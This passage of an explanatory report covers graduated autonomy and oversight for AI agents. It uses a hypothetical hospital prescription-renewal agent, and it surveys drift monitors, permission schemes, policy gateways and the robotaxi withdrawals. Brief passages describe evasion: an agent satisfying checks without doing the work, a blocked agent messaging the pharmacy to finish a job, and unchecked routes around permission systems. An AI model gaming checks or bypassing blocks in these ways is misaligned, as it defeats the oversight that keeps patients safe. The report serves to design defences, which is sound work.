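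*Recursive Governance* proposes a monitor for agents whose answers stay the same while the reasoning behind them changes. For each of the highest-risk agents, the monitor collects at least 500 samples of written reasoning at validation, converts them to embeddings, and measures how far the agent's recent reasoning has moved from them. In a simulation with 17 agents, it flagged every agent whose reasoning had drifted and none of the sound ones.

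A more common way of setting the alarm level, which compares two halves of the validation samples, raised a mild warning for about 90% of the sound agents in the highest-risk group, because averages of small samples vary more than averages of large ones. If the hospital sets the level by comparing halves of 250 samples each, batches of 25 will vary about three times as much as the level allows for. For any monitor, the alarm level has to come from samples of the same size as the live batches. The detection result, however, comes only from simulated drift, and it doesn't show that real agents drift this way or that a change in written reasoning predicts wrong actions.

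No study yet seems to have followed deployed language-model agents for a year or two, as Kopanitsa did for prediction systems. Until one does, the hypothetical hospital should at least compare each month's audits with the original validation results, which would make a gradual rise in errors visible. If the agent's error rate rose by 0.05 percentage points a month, it would go from 0.5% to 1.1% in a year without any month's audits looking clearly different from the previous month's. The nightly fingerprint test should likewise keep its original stored answers until the hospital has validated a new version.

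## Turning the evidence into permission levels

The invented hospital now has validation results, a check on each request, the agent's own ratings, random audits and alarms for drift. These change the agent's permissions only if the hospital has decided in advance which result leads to which permission level. Several groups have published schemes for this, most of them in 2026, but none has yet reported results from an agent doing live work under its scheme.

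### What a permission covers

A permission should cover only the task, site and system version for which there is evidence. One of the invented hospital's entries might read, "The agent may release renewals of the 60 listed medicines for adult patients of our outpatient clinics, using the model, prompt and tools we tested, until 30 June 2027."

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in software that checks an agent's proposed actions in hospital coordination work, such as finding a patient a place in a nursing facility. It grants autonomy separately for each type of task, hospital unit and version of the written procedure. At Level 0 the agent's drafts have no effect, at Level 1 a person approves each action, and at Level 2 the agent can act alone, but only on defined, low-risk administrative tasks. The renewal agent would probably never get past Level 1, however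 few errors it made.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body set an agent's maximum level of autonomy. A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. After running its own private tests, the body would issue an "autonomy certificate" for that model, prompt and set of tools in that environment. Changing any of these would invalidate the certificate, though renewal could be quicker after a minor update.

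This is only a proposal, and a certificate would show how much the agent does without asking. It would not show how often the agent is wrong, which is the hospital's main question. An agent could hold a certificate for a high level and still get 4% of renewals wrong.

### How the limit moves with the stakes

The error limit depends on what an error costs, so one agent needs several limits. In the table, the invented hospital's review still costs $15 and catches 80% of errors, and only the cost of an error changes. Anticoagulants prevent blood clots, and a wrong dose can cause severe bleeding.

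| Action | Cost of an error | Error limit | Error-free cases needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment message | $50 | 37.5% | 7 |
| Prescription renewal | $3,000 | 0.625% | 478 |
| Anticoagulant change | $100,000 | about 0.019% | about 16,000 |

If the hospital changed four anticoagulant doses a day, collecting 16,000 cases would take 11 years, and a single error would raise the requirement to about 25,000. The hospital can't collect that evidence before the agent or the patients change, so the agent should only draft these dose changes.

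The 37.5% limit for appointment messages is too high to use on its own. The formula compares an agent acting alone with the same agent under review, but not with having no agent at all. A hospital that got a third of its appointment messages wrong would go back to having staff send them. Low-stakes tasks therefore need a second limit, such as the error rate of the staff who did the work before.

Some schemes use ratings instead of dollars. In *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, the team rates how well defined a task is, how easy the output is to check, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done on that task so far. A matrix turns the ratings into one of four tiers. When all the other ratings are the best possible, a task where an error would be minor reaches the top tier, where the AI works independently within set limits, but a task where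 an error would be serious stops at the second tier, where a person reviews everything.

This is easier than estimating harm in dollars, and it would keep the renewal agent under full review. But "serious" covers both the $3,000 renewal and the $100,000 anticoagulant change, so the matrix puts a task that needs 478 good cases in the same category as one that needs 16,000.

### When signals disagree

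If one signal supports acting alone and another doesn't, the more restrictive one should apply. Averaging them can hide a serious problem. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, describe a system called RiskGate that tracks three safety margins. They cover drift in the agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of different groups, and the stability of the system's own thresholds. An overall index combines the margins with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a negative margin means the agent has crossed a limit. Suppose the margins are 0.8, −0.5 and 0.8. The index is then

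0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.41,

which counts as healthy although the agent is treating one group much worse than the others. RiskGate therefore also classifies the agent by its worst margin. Its checks run in sequence, and each can block an action but none can unblock one. An automatic controller can tighten the thresholds or stop the agent, but only people can loosen them.

Marín and Chaudhary did not test this on a running agent. They judged from its design how well it would cover eleven documented agent failures, and rated the coverage high for two, partial for eight and low for one. They also say they prefer false alarms to missed dangers, but when RiskGate adjusts its drift thresholds, it penalises a needless block twice as heavily as a missed anomaly.

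A small pilot shows the same problem with averages. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) had one language model score another's professional advice on six qualities. When the topic of the requests changed, the average score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear and realistic next step fell to 0.770.

When the most restrictive signal sets the agent's permissions, every added signal brings more false alarms. Suppose the invented hospital has ten signals, each gives one false alarm a year, and the hospital reviews every familiar renewal for a week after each alarm. At $510 a day, the reviews cost $35,700 a year, about a fifth of what the hospital saves by letting the agent act alone. Marín and Chaudhary deal with this by dividing a fixed false-alarm allowance among the signals. With a 1% allowance and two drift monitors, each monitor gets 0.5%.

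### Quick withdrawal and slow promotion

The hospital shouldn't wait for proof that the agent has become less accurate before withdrawing a permission. Suppose that after a warning, the agent's error rate on familiar renewals has either stayed at 0.5% or risen to 1.5%. If the rate hasn't changed, reviewing all 170 renewals costs $510 a day more than letting the agent act alone. If it has risen, reviewing them saves $3,570 a day. Review is therefore worthwhile when the chance of a rise is more than 510 / (510 + 3,570), or one in eight, so the hospital should be at least seven-eighths sure that the rate hasn't risen before letting the agent act alone.

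Using the same threshold to grant and withdraw permission would make the permission flip back and forth. Suppose the hospital let the agent act alone after any month in which audits put its error rate below 0.625%, and withdrew the permission after any other month. With 510 audits a month, four errors would be enough to withdraw it. Audits of an agent with a constant error rate of 0.5% would find at least four errors in about one month in four, so the agent would lose its permission about three times a year by chance.

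The hospital would do better to withdraw permission when the cumulative sum of audited errors reaches 4, which happens by chance about once in 2.6 years, and to use a separate test for promotion. That test could allow at most 12 errors in 2,000 newly checked renewals. Passing it shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, and an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has about a 79% chance of passing.

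Weber and Taneja also use different rules for promotion and demotion. Their agent first only observes, then writes drafts in isolation, then writes drafts that take effect once a person approves them, and finally acts alone. It has a separate level for each skill. Promotions after the first depend on the correction rate, which is the share of a set of consecutive outputs that a person had to correct. The rate must be below a fixed limit and lower than it was three sets earlier. If the organisation has a reliable automatic quality score, enough of the outputs must pass that too. A person must then authorise the promotion. Demotion is automatic when the correction rate exceeds a separate limit or the inputs become too unfamiliar.

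The requirement to improve suits an agent that starts badly, but not one that was good from the beginning. An agent with a steady correction rate of 0.5% would meet it only about 44% of the time with sets of 1,000 outputs. An agent with no corrections could never meet it, because its rate can't fall below zero. "No worse than before" would be a better requirement. Weber and Taneja also warn that corrections may be rare because reviewers have stopped looking carefully, and recommend planting occasional errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. Their pilot used only 40 to 60 prompts for each condition and did not test promotion or demotion.

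In HAIF, promotion to the second tier takes at least three work cycles, promotion to the third takes five more, and promotion to the fourth takes another eight, with no critical errors in the period under review. With the two-week cycles in Bara's example, reaching the fourth tier takes at least 32 weeks. But the amount of evidence depends on the number of cases, not the number of cycles. A team that delegates ten tasks of one kind per cycle has 80 cases after eight cycles, and even with no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 3.7%.

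Demotion in HAIF is immediate after a critical error or when the team has too few people to check the work. It also follows two consecutive cycles above the error threshold. The staffing rule could backfire, because a lower tier needs more checking. Bara has demonstrated the scheme only in an invented scenario and says the thresholds are estimates that still need calibration.

ClinGuard withdraws permissions the fastest, using what Wu and colleagues call a circuit breaker. Problems with a single transaction, such as a failed delivery, should lower the agent's permission level within seconds and can stop an action already under way. A cumulative sum tracks slower changes and can lower the level, but it can't stop an action in progress. The breaker also responds when the checks start approving everything, since the agent may have learned to satisfy them without doing the work.

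Wu and colleagues tested the checks by planting five kinds of fault in 300 proposals. The software caught 91% of 1,000 faults in synthetic patient records and 87% of 500 in records from real past patients. The researchers derived the faults from the checks' own rules, so these rates don't show how well the software would catch errors that arise naturally. No proposal reached final approval, partly because the records lacked required forms, so the test also can't show how often the software would let good work through. The breaker itself was encouragingly fast, taking less than a millisecond. A randomised trial at Duke is still at the planning stage.

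Promotion can also depend on evidence about individual pieces of work. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) proposes five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended. An agent can hand back work without step-by-step approval only if every claim that a task is finished has either an independent check made after the last edit or a label saying it lacks one. Several agents can build on each other's work only if at least 95% of these claims have such a check.

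In 45 real sessions with one developer, only 42% of the tasks that agents marked complete after editing had a recorded check. The 95% gate is therefore far from current practice, at least for this developer. Khan and Kumar K S have not tested the gates, and their prototype records whether a check ran but not whether it passed. For renewals, a similar gate could require the log to show that the agent opened the patient's latest kidney result before every release.

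### Letting every permission expire

Most reasons for withdrawing a permission apply only after something happens. If pharmacists stop doing audits, for example, the cumulative sum never rises and the agent keeps its permission. With an expiry date, the permission ends unless someone presents recent evidence. Feng and colleagues' certificates lapse when the agent or its environment changes, but they lack this protection because they have no time limit.

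A permission's term should depend on how fast evidence accumulates. Suppose the invented hospital renews a permission only if audits since the last renewal show an error rate below 1%. At 17 audits a day, an agent whose error rate has stayed at 0.5% would have about a 63% chance of passing after three months and about 93% after six. A three-month term would therefore often end a good permission because there were too few audits, so six months is more sensible.

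### Matching the check to the action

A person's approval isn't the only possible check. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, describe software that chooses a check for each tool call by weighing the chance that the call is wrong against the consequences. It estimates the chance of error p and the harm c on a scale from 0 to 1, and picks the option with the lowest value of

γ × p × c + cost of the option,

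where γ is the share of errors that gets past the check. In their simulation, γ is 1 for no check, 0.42 for automatic verification, 0.15 for a trial run in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) and 0.04 for a person's approval. A sandbox is available only for actions that can be undone, and a person's approval only for serious ones that can't.

Suppose two calls each have a 20% chance of being wrong. The option with the lowest score determines the permission level. Under the paper's nominal settings, verification adds 0.02 to the score and approval adds about 0.054. If the first call could do harm of 0.1, going ahead scores 0.020 and verification scores 0.028, so the agent goes ahead. If the second call is irreversible and could do harm of 0.9, going ahead scores 0.180, verification 0.096 and approval 0.061, so a person decides. A rule based only on the agent's confidence would treat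 the two calls alike.

The simulation covered 20 rounds of 6,000 runs, with 20 actions in each run. All the rules below used the same amount of computing.

| Rule | Runs with a serious error | Actions sent to a person | Runs with no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of error only | 14.8% | 6.9% | 48.8% |
| Harm only | 4.4% | 13.8% | 43.5% |
| Chance × harm | 5.8% | 12.6% | 46.3% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 8.7% | 47.0% |
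| CASEL with verification as the only check | 15.5% | 0% | 46.6% |
| CASEL with a risk budget for each run | 11.8% | 4.3% | 45.8% |

CASEL halved serious errors compared with ranking actions by the chance of error alone. Multiplying the chance of error by the harm did slightly better on serious errors, but sent 45% more actions to human reviewers. CASEL's formula therefore mainly saves reviewers' time. Much of CASEL's benefit came from having checks stronger than verification and matching them to whether an action could be undone. Giving each run a risk budget made results worse, because once a run had used up its budget, the software used checks on low-risk actions.

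All the error rates in the simulation are assumptions. The researchers assumed that a person's approval removes 96% of errors, for instance, whereas the invented hospital's clinicians catch 80%. When the researchers halved the effectiveness of every check, serious errors under CASEL rose to 21.0% of runs, compared with 24.3% for ranking by the chance of error. CASEL's advantage over that rule seems fairly robust, but a hospital shouldn't expect the same percentages.

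CASEL can also statistically guarantee a limit on average harm among actions that go ahead unchecked. Using 40,000 past cases, it couldn't guarantee a limit below 0.014, although the actual average was 0.0035. With 160,000 cases, it could guarantee 0.009. A guarantee for very rare or very harmful errors needs far more data than most hospitals have.

### A decision table for the hospital agent

The invented hospital could put its whole renewal policy in one table. If no row applies, the agent releases the renewal without prior review, and pharmacists audit a random tenth of these renewals. If several rows apply, the agent follows the most restrictive one. "Draft" means a clinician has to sign before the renewal is released.

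| Signal | Trigger | What the agent may still do | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's age, drug, blood test or language | Outside the validated conditions, or unknown | Draft this renewal | Software |
| Statistical input check | Request too unlike the validated cases | Draft this renewal | Software |
| Adverse-event model | Predicted risk of 10% or more | Draft this renewal | Software |
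| Agent's own rating | A rating whose checked error rate is above 0.625% | Draft this renewal | Software |
| Drug-safety notice | New advice on a listed drug | Draft renewals of that drug | Pharmacist or software |
| Model, prompt, tools or data feeds | Changed, unknown or out of date | Draft all renewals | Software |
| Rejection rate | 45 or more requests in a day | Release familiar renewals, with a clinician checking each one that evening, for a week | Software |
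| Nightly fingerprint test | 11 or more of 200 answers differ | Release familiar renewals, with a clinician checking each one that evening, for a week | Software |
| Audits | Cumulative sum reaches 4 | Draft all renewals | Software |
| Harm among patients scored below 10% | 55 or more events in 800 patients (40 expected) | Draft all renewals | Owner of the permission |
| Serious error | One wrong renewal that did or could have done serious harm | Draft renewals of that drug, or all renewals if the cause is unclear | Any clinician or pharmacist |
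| Staff concern | Any report | Draft the renewals concerned until the owner decides | Any member of staff |
| Action outside the agent's permission | Any | Nothing | Software or any member of staff |
| Expiry | Six months without renewal | Draft all renewals | Software |

The first four rows affect one request at a time and will apply many times a day. The others should apply rarely. The hospital should record each time one does and what it later found, because a row that produces only false alarms needs a different threshold.

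### Who may withdraw permission, and who must

In HAIF, any team member can demote the AI without formal approval. The same rule makes sense for the invented hospital, because a mistaken withdrawal costs about $510 a day and the owner can reverse it the next morning. The owner is a named person, such as the chief pharmacist, who must act on the table's triggers and answer for the result. Only the owner should be able to raise a permission level, with the evidence attached, though the agent may ask for a review at any time.

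European Union law will also require some withdrawals. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the AI Act's duties for deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems. Deployers must monitor how a system works. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

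This duty does not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July 2026. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the new dates for deployers and providers are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products, so the later date would apply to a high-risk renewal agent that is part of a medical device.

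The legal duty has fewer levels than the hospital's table. It requires the deployer to suspend use of the system, and it is unclear whether switching the agent to drafts would be enough. A European hospital should therefore have a way to turn the agent off completely, and should decide beforehand who contacts the authority. The duty applies when the deployer has "reason to consider" that there is a risk, and a hospital that ignored its own alarms would struggle to argue that it had no such reason.

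### Whether exact thresholds are misleading

The 0.625% limit is less exact than it looks. If a wrong renewal might cost from $2,000 to $4,500, the limit could be anywhere from 0.94% down to 0.42%. Published thresholds have similar weaknesses. Wu and colleagues describe their 0.9 confidence cut-off as a starting default, and Marín and Chaudhary chose many of RiskGate's settings by judgement. Staff may trust such numbers too much, or stop thinking about a case once it meets the threshold.

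Vague wording also causes problems, though. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes three levels of authority for clinical AI and would allow direct action only after "convincing confirmation of safe and stable behavior". Two managers could disagree about whether the same audits were convincing, and the one with a backlog of renewals would probably be more willing to accept them.

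In Bara's scenario, for example, the team finds an error in AI-written software tests that its random sample had missed. It raises the sample from 15% to 25% and leaves the AI's tier unchanged, because someone caught the error at a later stage. That may well be the right decision, but the scenario gives no error threshold for that tier, so nobody can tell whether the team applied its rule or made an exception.

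Setting the numbers beforehand therefore seems better, provided the hospital also records how uncertain they are. Often the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. The 4% error rate for unfamiliar renewals, for example, is above the limit at any cost per error between $2,000 and $4,500. The uncertainty does matter for familiar renewals, but the possible loss is modest. If an error costs $4,500, letting the agent act alone loses $510 a day instead of saving the $510 the hospital expected.

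ClinGuard's rules for changing thresholds are a sensible compromise. Each hospital can adjust its thresholds within a declared range, but can't switch off basic requirements, such as the rule that unresolved uncertainty never counts as approval. Before a change takes effect, the hospital reruns past cases to see which actions the new threshold would start to allow or block. The invented hospital could add a rule that stricter thresholds take effect at once and looser ones only after a week, so that nobody can loosen a threshold on the day it triggers an alarm.

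## Withdrawing permission and handing work to people

When a row in the hospital's decision table applies, software has to block the actions the agent may no longer take, and people have to take over the work. The block can fail if the agent still has an unblocked route to the prescribing system, and the handover can fail if 170 extra renewals a day go to clinicians who have no time for them.

### Blocking actions outside the model

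An instruction in the prompt to stop releasing renewals works only if the model follows it, so the block belongs outside the agent, like the input checks. A policy engine is a separate program that checks every tool call against written rules and either passes it on or refuses it.

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design of this kind that customers can build from Amazon's cloud products. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against policies written in Cedar, a language for access rules. It refuses a call if no policy permits it or if any policy forbids it. The system demotes an agent by adding a prohibition, without changing the agent itself. At the lowest of the four permission levels, the agent sees only two tools and can only read and list.

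The gateway also omits from the agent's tool list any tool that current policies could never allow. An agent is unlikely to call a tool it has never seen, but the gateway still checks every call. In an emergency, an operator can add a policy that refuses every call, which typically takes effect within seconds. When one agent delegates to another, the lowest permission level in the chain applies, so a demoted agent can't get its renewals released by delegating them to another agent.

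AWS gives no results from live use. Its scoring system uses only the last 50 actions, which is too few to catch rare errors reliably. An agent that gets 1.5% of renewals wrong would make no errors in 47% of 50-renewal windows. The invented hospital could use the gateway and keep its own triggers.

If the hospital removes the release tool but the agent can still send messages, the agent may try to finish the job by writing to the pharmacy. The hospital should replace the tool with another, such as "send to clinician", and block messages that would amount to a prescription.

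Short-lived credentials, the digital keys that let an agent into other systems, protect against a monitor that has stopped working. Suppose the hospital's monitor issues a new credential every 15 minutes, as long as its checks pass. If the monitor crashes, the agent's last credential expires within 15 minutes, even if nobody has noticed the crash. With 170 familiar renewals spread over a ten-hour day, the agent could release about four more before that credential expired, compared with 136 if credentials lasted eight hours.

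The drawback is that a fault in the monitor now stops an agent that is working correctly. This matters little for prescription renewals, because few patients need their tablets within the hour, but it would be a serious problem for an agent that adjusts a drip.

### Tool results that may be stale or mislabelled

A policy engine can apply the right rule to the wrong data. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to approve a transaction. The recorded risk score of 0.46 came from a sanctions screen, where the limit is 0.52, but an out-of-date label attributes it to a credit check, where the limit is 0.60. The score may also have risen by up to 0.10 since the tool returned it.

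| What might be wrong | Highest plausible score | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.46 | 0.60 | Allow |
| The score | 0.56 | 0.60 | Allow |
| The source | 0.46 | 0.52 | Allow |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.52 | Refuse |

Checking for each kind of error separately would miss the problem. CAGE therefore lists every source the record could plausibly have come from, applies the worst plausible score to each, and allows the action only if all of them pass. Otherwise a person decides. A renewal could have the same problem if another clinic had raised the dose and the patient's kidney function had fallen since the last test, since either change alone might be acceptable but not both together.

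Delattre and colleagues tested this on 10,000 records based on real card transactions. In 6,032 of them, the action was safe according to the record but unsafe under some plausible error. An exact check of the recorded values allowed all 6,032, a language model acting as judge allowed 92%, and the exact version of CAGE allowed none. The first and last results follow from how the researchers defined the cases, so they show that the method works as designed, not how often it would prevent harm. The researchers didn't measure how often such errors occur in live systems.

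On ordinary traffic, the exact version of the method let 57% of card decisions and 46% of telemetry decisions go ahead without human review. If it cleared 57% of the hypothetical hospital's familiar renewals, clinicians would have to review another 73 a day, taking more than seven hours. The hospital would probably want to use the method only for drugs where a stale result is dangerous.

The guarantee also depends on fresh data. In the card data, scores drifted beyond the allowed 0.10 after about ten seconds. As the researchers accepted older data, the share of unsafe actions that the whole system allowed rose from 1.8% to 7.1%. Kidney function changes much more slowly than card activity, but a medication list can change at any moment, which is another reason to repeat the input checks just before release.

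CAGE covers one decision at a time and assumes that every action passes through the check. Delattre and colleagues cite a stress test of existing permission systems in which an agent could make the same change by a route the system didn't check. The hospital should look for such routes itself, for example by trying to issue a test prescription with the agent's credentials and the gateway switched off.

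### Withdrawal in the middle of a task

When the hospital withdraws permission, the agent may be partway through several renewals. What should happen to each one depends on how far along it is.

| How far the agent has got | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | Stop, and send the request to a clinician | Nothing has changed yet |
| Draft written | Freeze it until a clinician signs or rejects it | A draft has no effect |
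| Old prescription cancelled, new one not issued | Undo the cancellation | The patient has no valid prescription |
| Renewal released, record not updated | Finish the entry and mark it for review | Other staff need to know about the renewal |
| Medicine not yet collected | Ask the pharmacy to hold it while a clinician checks | A clinician can still prevent harm |
| Medicine collected | Have a clinician check, and phone the patient if it is wrong | Software can't take the tablets back |

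In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a general method for long jobs that may fail partway. The designer splits the job into steps and gives each one a compensating step that reverses its effect. Reversing a step requires a record of the state before it, which the AWS design keeps.

The compensating steps need permission too. A policy that refuses every tool call would also refuse the one that restores a cancelled prescription. The invented hospital should therefore give that permission to separate software or a named pharmacist. Better still, the prescribing system could avoid the problem by cancelling the old prescription and issuing the new one in a single operation.

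When the hospital withdraws permission, it also has to decide whether to review work the agent has already finished. Suppose the agent's error rate on familiar renewals rose to 1.5% and the audits took 31 days to detect it. The agent would have released about 4,700 unaudited renewals in that time, about 71 of them wrong. Reviewing all 4,700 would cost about $71,000 and find about 57 of the errors, which would save $171,000 if none had yet done harm. So the review pays for itself if at least 42% of the harm is still avoidable. The hospital should first make sure the alarm wasn't false, and clinicians should then start with the newest renewals and the most dangerous drugs.

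### Switching to a simpler controller

An aircraft has to keep flying even when its controller is suspect, so engineers can't just turn the controller off. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the system while a simpler, better-understood one stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller if the complex one is about to put the system in an unsafe state. ASTM F3269, an industry standard first published in 2017, applies this idea, called runtime assurance, to aircraft functions too complex to verify by ordinary methods.

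The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. For a vehicle whose fallback is braking, that means

distance to the hazard > v × t + v² / (2a),

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, and a the deceleration. At 30 metres a second (67 mph), with a half-second delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the monitor has to act at least 90 metres away. If it waits until 60 metres, the simple controller will work perfectly and the vehicle will still crash.

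The US Air Force has used a system like this on F-16 fighters since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain and, if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls it upright and pulls up. It waits until the last moment so that it doesn't interfere with deliberate low flying.

The invented hospital could have a simple fallback of its own. Where pharmacy rules allow, ordinary software could issue one week's supply if a clinician renewed the same drug at the same dose within the past year and the patient has had no new diagnosis, abnormal result or hospital admission since. A wrong one-week supply usually does less harm than a wrong three-month one, though the hospital should exclude drugs such as lithium, where even a week can be dangerous. The fallback only postpones each patient's decision by a week.

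The comparison with aircraft has limits. An engineer can calculate where a fighter will be in two seconds, but there is no known way to do the same for how close an agent is to a harmful renewal. Many agent tasks also have no simple version, so the only fallback is to hand them to a person.

### When stopping causes harm

Automated driving also requires a fallback when no human is ready to take over. The car must be able to bring itself to a safe stop if it leaves its operating conditions or a part fails. The industry calls this result a "minimal risk condition". The hard part is choosing where and how to stop.

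In October 2023, a car struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so it started to pull over, dragging her 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but a fallback can make things worse when it relies on the same faulty interpretation of the situation as the main system.

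Stopping can also cause trouble when many systems do it at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 homes and businesses and turned off traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of intersections and other cars had to swerve around them. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

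Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one could mean moving another first. Remote staff may find this hard if they handle each car separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that in an earthquake or fire, hundreds of frozen cars could block emergency crews.

Asking a person is a reasonable fallback for one car at one junction. It failed because a single cause made many cars request help at the same time. The hypothetical hospital has the same weakness, since a new model version would send all 200 daily renewals to clinicians at once.

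Waymo withdrew its cars in stages, first telling them to pull over and park, then bringing them back to depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. California's 2026 rules for emergencies also treat work in progress separately from new work. When officials close an area, no more driverless cars may enter and any already inside must leave, Sierra Daily News reports. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* adds that officials can require a company to direct its fleet away within two minutes. A hospital could likewise stop new renewals at once but give the agent's software a few minutes to bring half-finished ones to a safe point.

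### Waymo leaves the freeways

Waymo began offering passengers driverless freeway trips in California in November 2025. In May 2026 it paused freeway trips nationwide after cars drove into closed construction zones. It gradually brought them back from late July, then withdrew its driverless cars from freeways in November.

The incidents continued. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight cases of cars in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to bar driverless operation on freeways, calling such operation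 an imminent hazard to public safety.

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, which also included Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo then recalled its fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a permanent remedy in late November, so the cars are staying off freeways for now.

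The cars were having trouble with closed lanes, but most of the freeway lanes they were banned from were open. The company couldn't rely on a narrower ban on entering closed lanes, because the cars would have had to recognize those lanes to obey it, and that ability had failed. It could enforce the wider ban because a map shows which roads are freeways. The hypothetical hospital may also need a wider ban. If the agent mishandles patients who cut their tablets in half, and the hospital has no data field for identifying them, it can withdraw the agent's permission for every drug that people commonly split.

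A good overall record did not prevent the ban either. Waymo calculates that over 270 million driverless miles its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and it reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. But a car among road workers could kill someone the first time it goes wrong, and miles driven elsewhere provide little evidence about that risk, so Waymo's record would be weak support for an argument that the ban was too cautious. The state also let the city service continue, which limited the disruption. The withdrawal still came about six weeks after the start of the period covered by the recall documents, which seems slow for a repeat of a known fault.

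### The work that comes back

On a normal day, staff at the invented hospital check 47 of the 200 renewals (30 unfamiliar ones and 17 audits). At six minutes each, that takes 4.7 hours. If the agent's permission is fully withdrawn, staff have to check all 200, which takes 20 hours. The hospital then needs two more people that day who can judge prescriptions.

Suppose it can find only ten hours of review a day. Clinicians then clear 100 renewals a day, and the backlog grows by 100. After a week, 700 requests are waiting, and a new one will take seven days to reach the front of the queue. From then on, patients who ask a week before running out won't get an answer in time. Sorting the queue by how many tablets each patient has left would help, as would the one-week supplies, but neither adds reviewers.

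A narrower withdrawal is much easier to handle. The 170 familiar renewals are spread over 60 drugs, so withdrawing permission for one drug adds about three reviews a day, or 17 minutes. The hospital should plan for full withdrawal by listing whom to call and deciding what other work they will drop.

Tired reviewers also catch fewer errors. If the agent's error rate on familiar renewals has risen to 1.5%, reviewing everything saves $3,570 a day, provided clinicians still catch 80% of errors. If the extra work lowers their catch rate to 50% for all 200 renewals, the saving falls to $195. If the catch rate falls below about 48%, the hospital would do better to let clinicians concentrate on the 30 unfamiliar cases, even though the agent is making three times as many errors as before on the rest. The hospital should then find more reviewers or switch to the simple fallback.

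### Reviewers who miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. In one set of 40 mammograms, the suggestion was wrong for 12. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did so 82% and 46% of the time.

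People can still do better with AI than without it. In 2025, Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women in which screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. When a tool is nearly always right, its benefits can outweigh the harm from the bias. After a withdrawal, however, the hospital has a specific reason to think the tool is wrong more often than usual, so clinicians should review cases blind, as the auditors do, even if some then take longer than six minutes.

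Errors are also harder to notice when they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. In the invented hospital, 1 in 25 unfamiliar renewals is wrong, but only about 1 in 98 of all 200 renewals is. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that most such misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer, and argued that many came from answering too quickly. The hospital could give clinicians ten minutes to take back a signature.

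Too many warnings make the problem worse. Karen Nanji and colleagues found in 2014 that clinicians overrode 53% of about 157,000 medication alerts in outpatient care. In a 2017 study by Jessica Ancker and colleagues, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit. Nanji's reviewers judged about half of the overrides they examined to be appropriate, so overriding isn't always a sign of fatigue. When an agent loses permission, it is more useful to tell staff what has changed, with a message such as "Check the dose, because the agent has been reading old medication lists", than to send them 200 identical warnings.

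### Losing the skill to take over

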